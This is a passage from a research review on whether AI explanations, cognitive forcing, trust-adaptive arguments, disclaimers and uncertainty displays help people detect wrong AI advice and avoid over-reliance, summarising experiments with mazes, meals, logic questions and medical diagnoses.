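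Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the AI's answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the AI reached it. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and ask whether people given advice with explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People did better on all five tasks where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed checking. They did better on only three of the other 24, and on those three, advice without explanations had also been enough.

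The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, presumably knowing how each study had turned out. They also classify the logic questions used by Bansal and colleagues as a task where explanations don't allow checking, but Cohen and colleagues later found large gains from justifications on similar questions. Whether people can check an answer seems to depend on the particular explanation as well as the task.

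An explanation may also make one answer easy to check but not its opposite. If the AI's answer is that 8,629 is prime, no single multiplication can confirm it, and a reader would have to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes. A path drawn from the entrance to the exit proves that a maze has a solution, but a path that crosses a wall does not prove that it has none.

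They also imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. They predict that showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, because people would still have to find the other two routes. Showing the shortest path to each exit would let people compare the distances. Nobody had tested this prediction, but it fits the success of Cohen and colleagues' justifications, which discussed every option.

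Even a poor AI can be useful if people can easily check its answers. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories and gets 80% right alone. The AI gets only 10% right, but its explanations let the person tell with certainty which answers are right. If the person accepts those answers and sorts the remaining images alone, they get 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82% right.

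### When is checking worth the effort?

A checkable explanation does nothing for someone who doesn't check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of this idea, the AI is wrong with probability *q*, a right answer is worth *B* more than a wrong one, and checking costs *k* in time and effort. If checking always exposes a mistake and lets the person fix it, it is worthwhile when

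*q* × *B* > *k*.

If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer earns a 50-cent bonus, checking the AI's answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the bonus is only 1 cent, checking is worth at most 0.2 cents of effort. A good explanation reduces the effort needed to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them reachable. Some people saw only the AI's choice of exit, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

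On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it led them to accept fewer wrong answers and improved their accuracy. The researchers had correctly predicted no improvement on the small mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves, but had expected one on the medium mazes.

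Another group saw the same path written out as a list of moves ("left, left, up, right"). To check it, they had to trace every move through the maze, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no path. Fifteen people saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people accept fewer wrong answers, as the account predicts.

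Mazes are an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer had a visible flaw that anyone could recognise. When software highlights the word "amazing" in a hotel review, the reader has no comparable flaw to notice.

### Fluency and the feeling of understanding

The effort of checking explains why people leave an explanation unchecked, but not why an unchecked explanation would make them more willing to accept the answer. The written path did not make people more willing to accept it in the maze experiments, but prose justifications did in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, so there must be another cause besides effort.

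One possible reason explanations persuade is that people take smooth, detailed text as a sign that its author knows the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate, as this account would predict. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the questions unaided, so they had little to go on except the text. Forceful wording may have less effect than length, since the most persuasive justifications in Marusich and colleagues' experiment did not raise reliance further.

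Explanations may also persuade by creating an illusion of understanding. People may feel that they know how the AI reached its answer and mistake that feeling for knowing that the answer is right. The illusion should shrink when people have to predict what the AI would do in a new case, because they would discover what they don't understand about it.

There is some evidence that explanations make people feel they understand an AI, but less that this feeling leads them to accept its answers. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study often felt that a justification had helped them understand the AI, even though another model had written it, but this does not show that the feeling made them accept the answer. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., people who could better predict the model's output did not follow it more closely.

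These causes call for different remedies. Easier checking or higher rewards should help people who are saving effort, while people who judge by fluency need wording that varies with the quality of the answer. Most designs that researchers have tested try to make people think harder.

### Making people decide or wait first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested steps that interrupt a quick judgement, known in medicine as cognitive forcing. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to use instead, with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

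Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, decide for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds. These three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the researchers combined their results.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
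| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy, so people must have rejected more correct advice too. The averages imply that they followed correct advice about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. On those figures, *d′*, which measures how well people tell correct advice from incorrect, was about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without. Forcing therefore seems to have made people somewhat better at judging the advice, as well as more cautious. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did far worse than people who had no AI.

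The forcing designs took more time, and people rated them as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, though not significantly. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance.

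A larger test of one of these designs had the opposite result. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of them. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the other half made their own prediction first.

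Deciding first raised the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6. The odds of agreeing with the AI in general rose by a factor of only about 1.2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. People who decided first therefore seem to have become slightly worse at judging the advice, not just more willing to take it. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Their average trust in the AI did not change significantly.

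Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's view of it. The kind of mistake may also matter. In the meal experiment, the overlooked ingredient was visible in the photograph, so a second look could reveal the error. In the student experiment, the researchers chose the AI's four mistakes at random and the explanations highlighted only facts that supported its prediction, so more thought was less likely to reveal the errors. Every participant saw the same four mistakes, so the result may partly reflect the particular students in those cases.

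Other experiments have favoured having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to commit to a diagnosis first. Because results are mixed, developers cannot yet assume that this step will reduce over-reliance.

### Adapting the support to the user's trust

Making people think harder about every case wastes effort when they are already judging well. *Adjust for Trust* tests a more selective approach. Lay people each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

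Doctors' trust predicted their mistakes on the next problem. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers therefore gave people an argument for the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when it was above 8. They measured inappropriate reliance by adding the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice they accepted. Supporting arguments reduced this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task and the AI. Counter-arguments reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high.

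This total is informative because greater caution alone would hardly change it. In the notation of the first section, people reject a share 1 − *H* of right advice and accept a share *F* of wrong advice, so the total is 1 − (*H* − *F*) and falls only if the gap between *H* and *F* widens. In a further test with a small language model, Llama 3.1, the total when trust was low or high fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the gap grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

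The experiments had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people in each group. Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because those who saw a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In a separate test, a 10-second pause at times of high trust reduced errors even when people saw no argument.

The larger obstacle is that ordinary software has no measure of how much its user trusts it. People would have to keep rating their trust, which would soon become tiresome. The researchers tried to infer trust from each person's history with the AI, but their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings. They also warn that someone could use such estimates to manipulate people. Even when used with good intentions, the design shows a sceptical user only the case for the answer. The two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested avoid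 this problem because everyone sees both sides.

### Disclaimers, highlights and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of changing a language model's advice. One added a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information". Another highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning.

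The 400 participants each answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, which was right on half the logic questions. The table covers the logic questions on which the person's initial answer differed from the AI's.

| Change to the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | *d′* |
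|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Missing answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

On these questions, all three changes reduced over-reliance, although the result for the disclaimer was borderline. Highlights and missing answers also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed (p = 0.04).

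It is surprising that a single sentence worked, since most chatbots already carry a similar warning and people over-rely on them anyway. The result may be due to chance, because Bo and colleagues report 36 comparisons of this kind across the two tasks, and about two would reach statistical significance even if none of the changes worked. The disclaimer did not significantly improve this ratio on the jars, and none of the changes significantly improved accuracy on either task. Across all groups, people got 46.1% of the logic questions right after seeing the advice, less than the 50% they would have scored by accepting all of it.

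In the jar task, leaving out the answer made people more cautious but no better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. They moved towards helpful advice 67% of the time, down from 91%, and towards unhelpful advice 57% of the time, down from 85%. Their *d′*, which measures how well they distinguished the two, barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.26.

The disclaimer took hardly any extra time to read. Highlights took longer, and missing answers nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice for the jars, relative to their first attempt. Each change made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlights also made it seem less accurate. People also didn't notice their own errors. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

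### Showing how sure the model is

Knowing how uncertain a model is about each answer might help people decide which answers to doubt. A disclaimer can't do this because it is the same for every answer. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. In their illustration, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 46%, while a person who reads its explanation thinks the answer is 95% likely to be right.

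Steyvers describes two gaps between people and models (quoted in UC Irvine, 2025). The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. People who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right.

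The researchers then had the models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence, each in three lengths. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's actual confidence, which adds only a few words to an answer. The matched wording helped people tell right answers from wrong ones because it gave them information that the usual explanations had left out, whereas hedging every answer would only have made them more cautious.

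The method depends on the model's confidence being lower when its answer is wrong, which was often not the case for ChatGPT-5 on Cohen and colleagues' logic questions. Steyvers and colleagues also used older models, and they mainly measured people's estimates of whether an answer was right, not the decisions people would make with it.

More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links and search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

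People who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the AI more often. A score for the whole answer or each step did not change how often people agreed, but it made them less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did less checking themselves, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

Part of the problem may be what the scores measure. The uncertainty of a word was 100% minus the probability the model had given it. A word can therefore score as uncertain because the model gave similar probabilities to "large" and "big", even though both would state the same fact. A false sentence can also be made up entirely of words the model gave high probabilities, so an answer with few marked words may look more reliable than it is. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers with good uncertainty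 scores, because they wanted to test the scores that current methods produce, which often understate uncertainty.

### Do the effects last?

Each of these experiments took place in a single session, usually of 10 to 20 minutes, so none can show whether a design would still work after a month. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer. Anthropic's testers grew less careful with Claude Code's approval prompts even within one session.

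*Adjust for Trust* reports that counter-arguments helped less when people saw them on every problem than when they appeared only at times of high trust. The researchers suggest that people examine such arguments less closely when they see them every time. If so, designers should save interruptions for the cases that most need them.

Practice could also make some designs more useful. Bo and colleagues think people might learn to interpret highlighted words with training. Feedback might help too, but in much real work people find out whether the AI was right only late or not at all.

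### Checking an AI that is far more able

As an AI becomes more accurate, checking each of its answers becomes less worthwhile. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If a minute of checking costs 50 cents, then by the simple rule above, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $50,000.

Imperfect checking can make decisions worse. In a made-up example, an AI is right in 990 of 1,000 cases. Its user catches 8 of the 10 mistakes but also rejects 5% of the right answers, or about 50. With a *d′* of about 2.5, this user tells right answers from wrong ones far better than people did in any of the experiments above. But if the user then gets 60% of the rejected cases right alone, they fix about 5 of the AI's mistakes and replace about 20 right answers with wrong ones. Accepting everything would have been better,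 unless the mistakes they caught were much more serious than the ones they added.

A check that never rejects a right answer avoids this loss. Multiplying 89 by 97 confirms that 8,633 is not prime, even if the AI is much better at arithmetic than the person checking. Fok and Weld compare such cases to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions can be very slow to find but are quick to confirm. People can check a more able AI on problems like these if they know enough to recognise a correct solution.

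Many of the decisions for which people want advice depend on what someone will do in future. Fok and Weld note that no explanation can prove such a prediction correct, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the decision-maker nor the AI can see. A loan officer can check an applicant's income and look up how often the AI's past predictions came true, but cannot confirm in advance that the applicant will repay.
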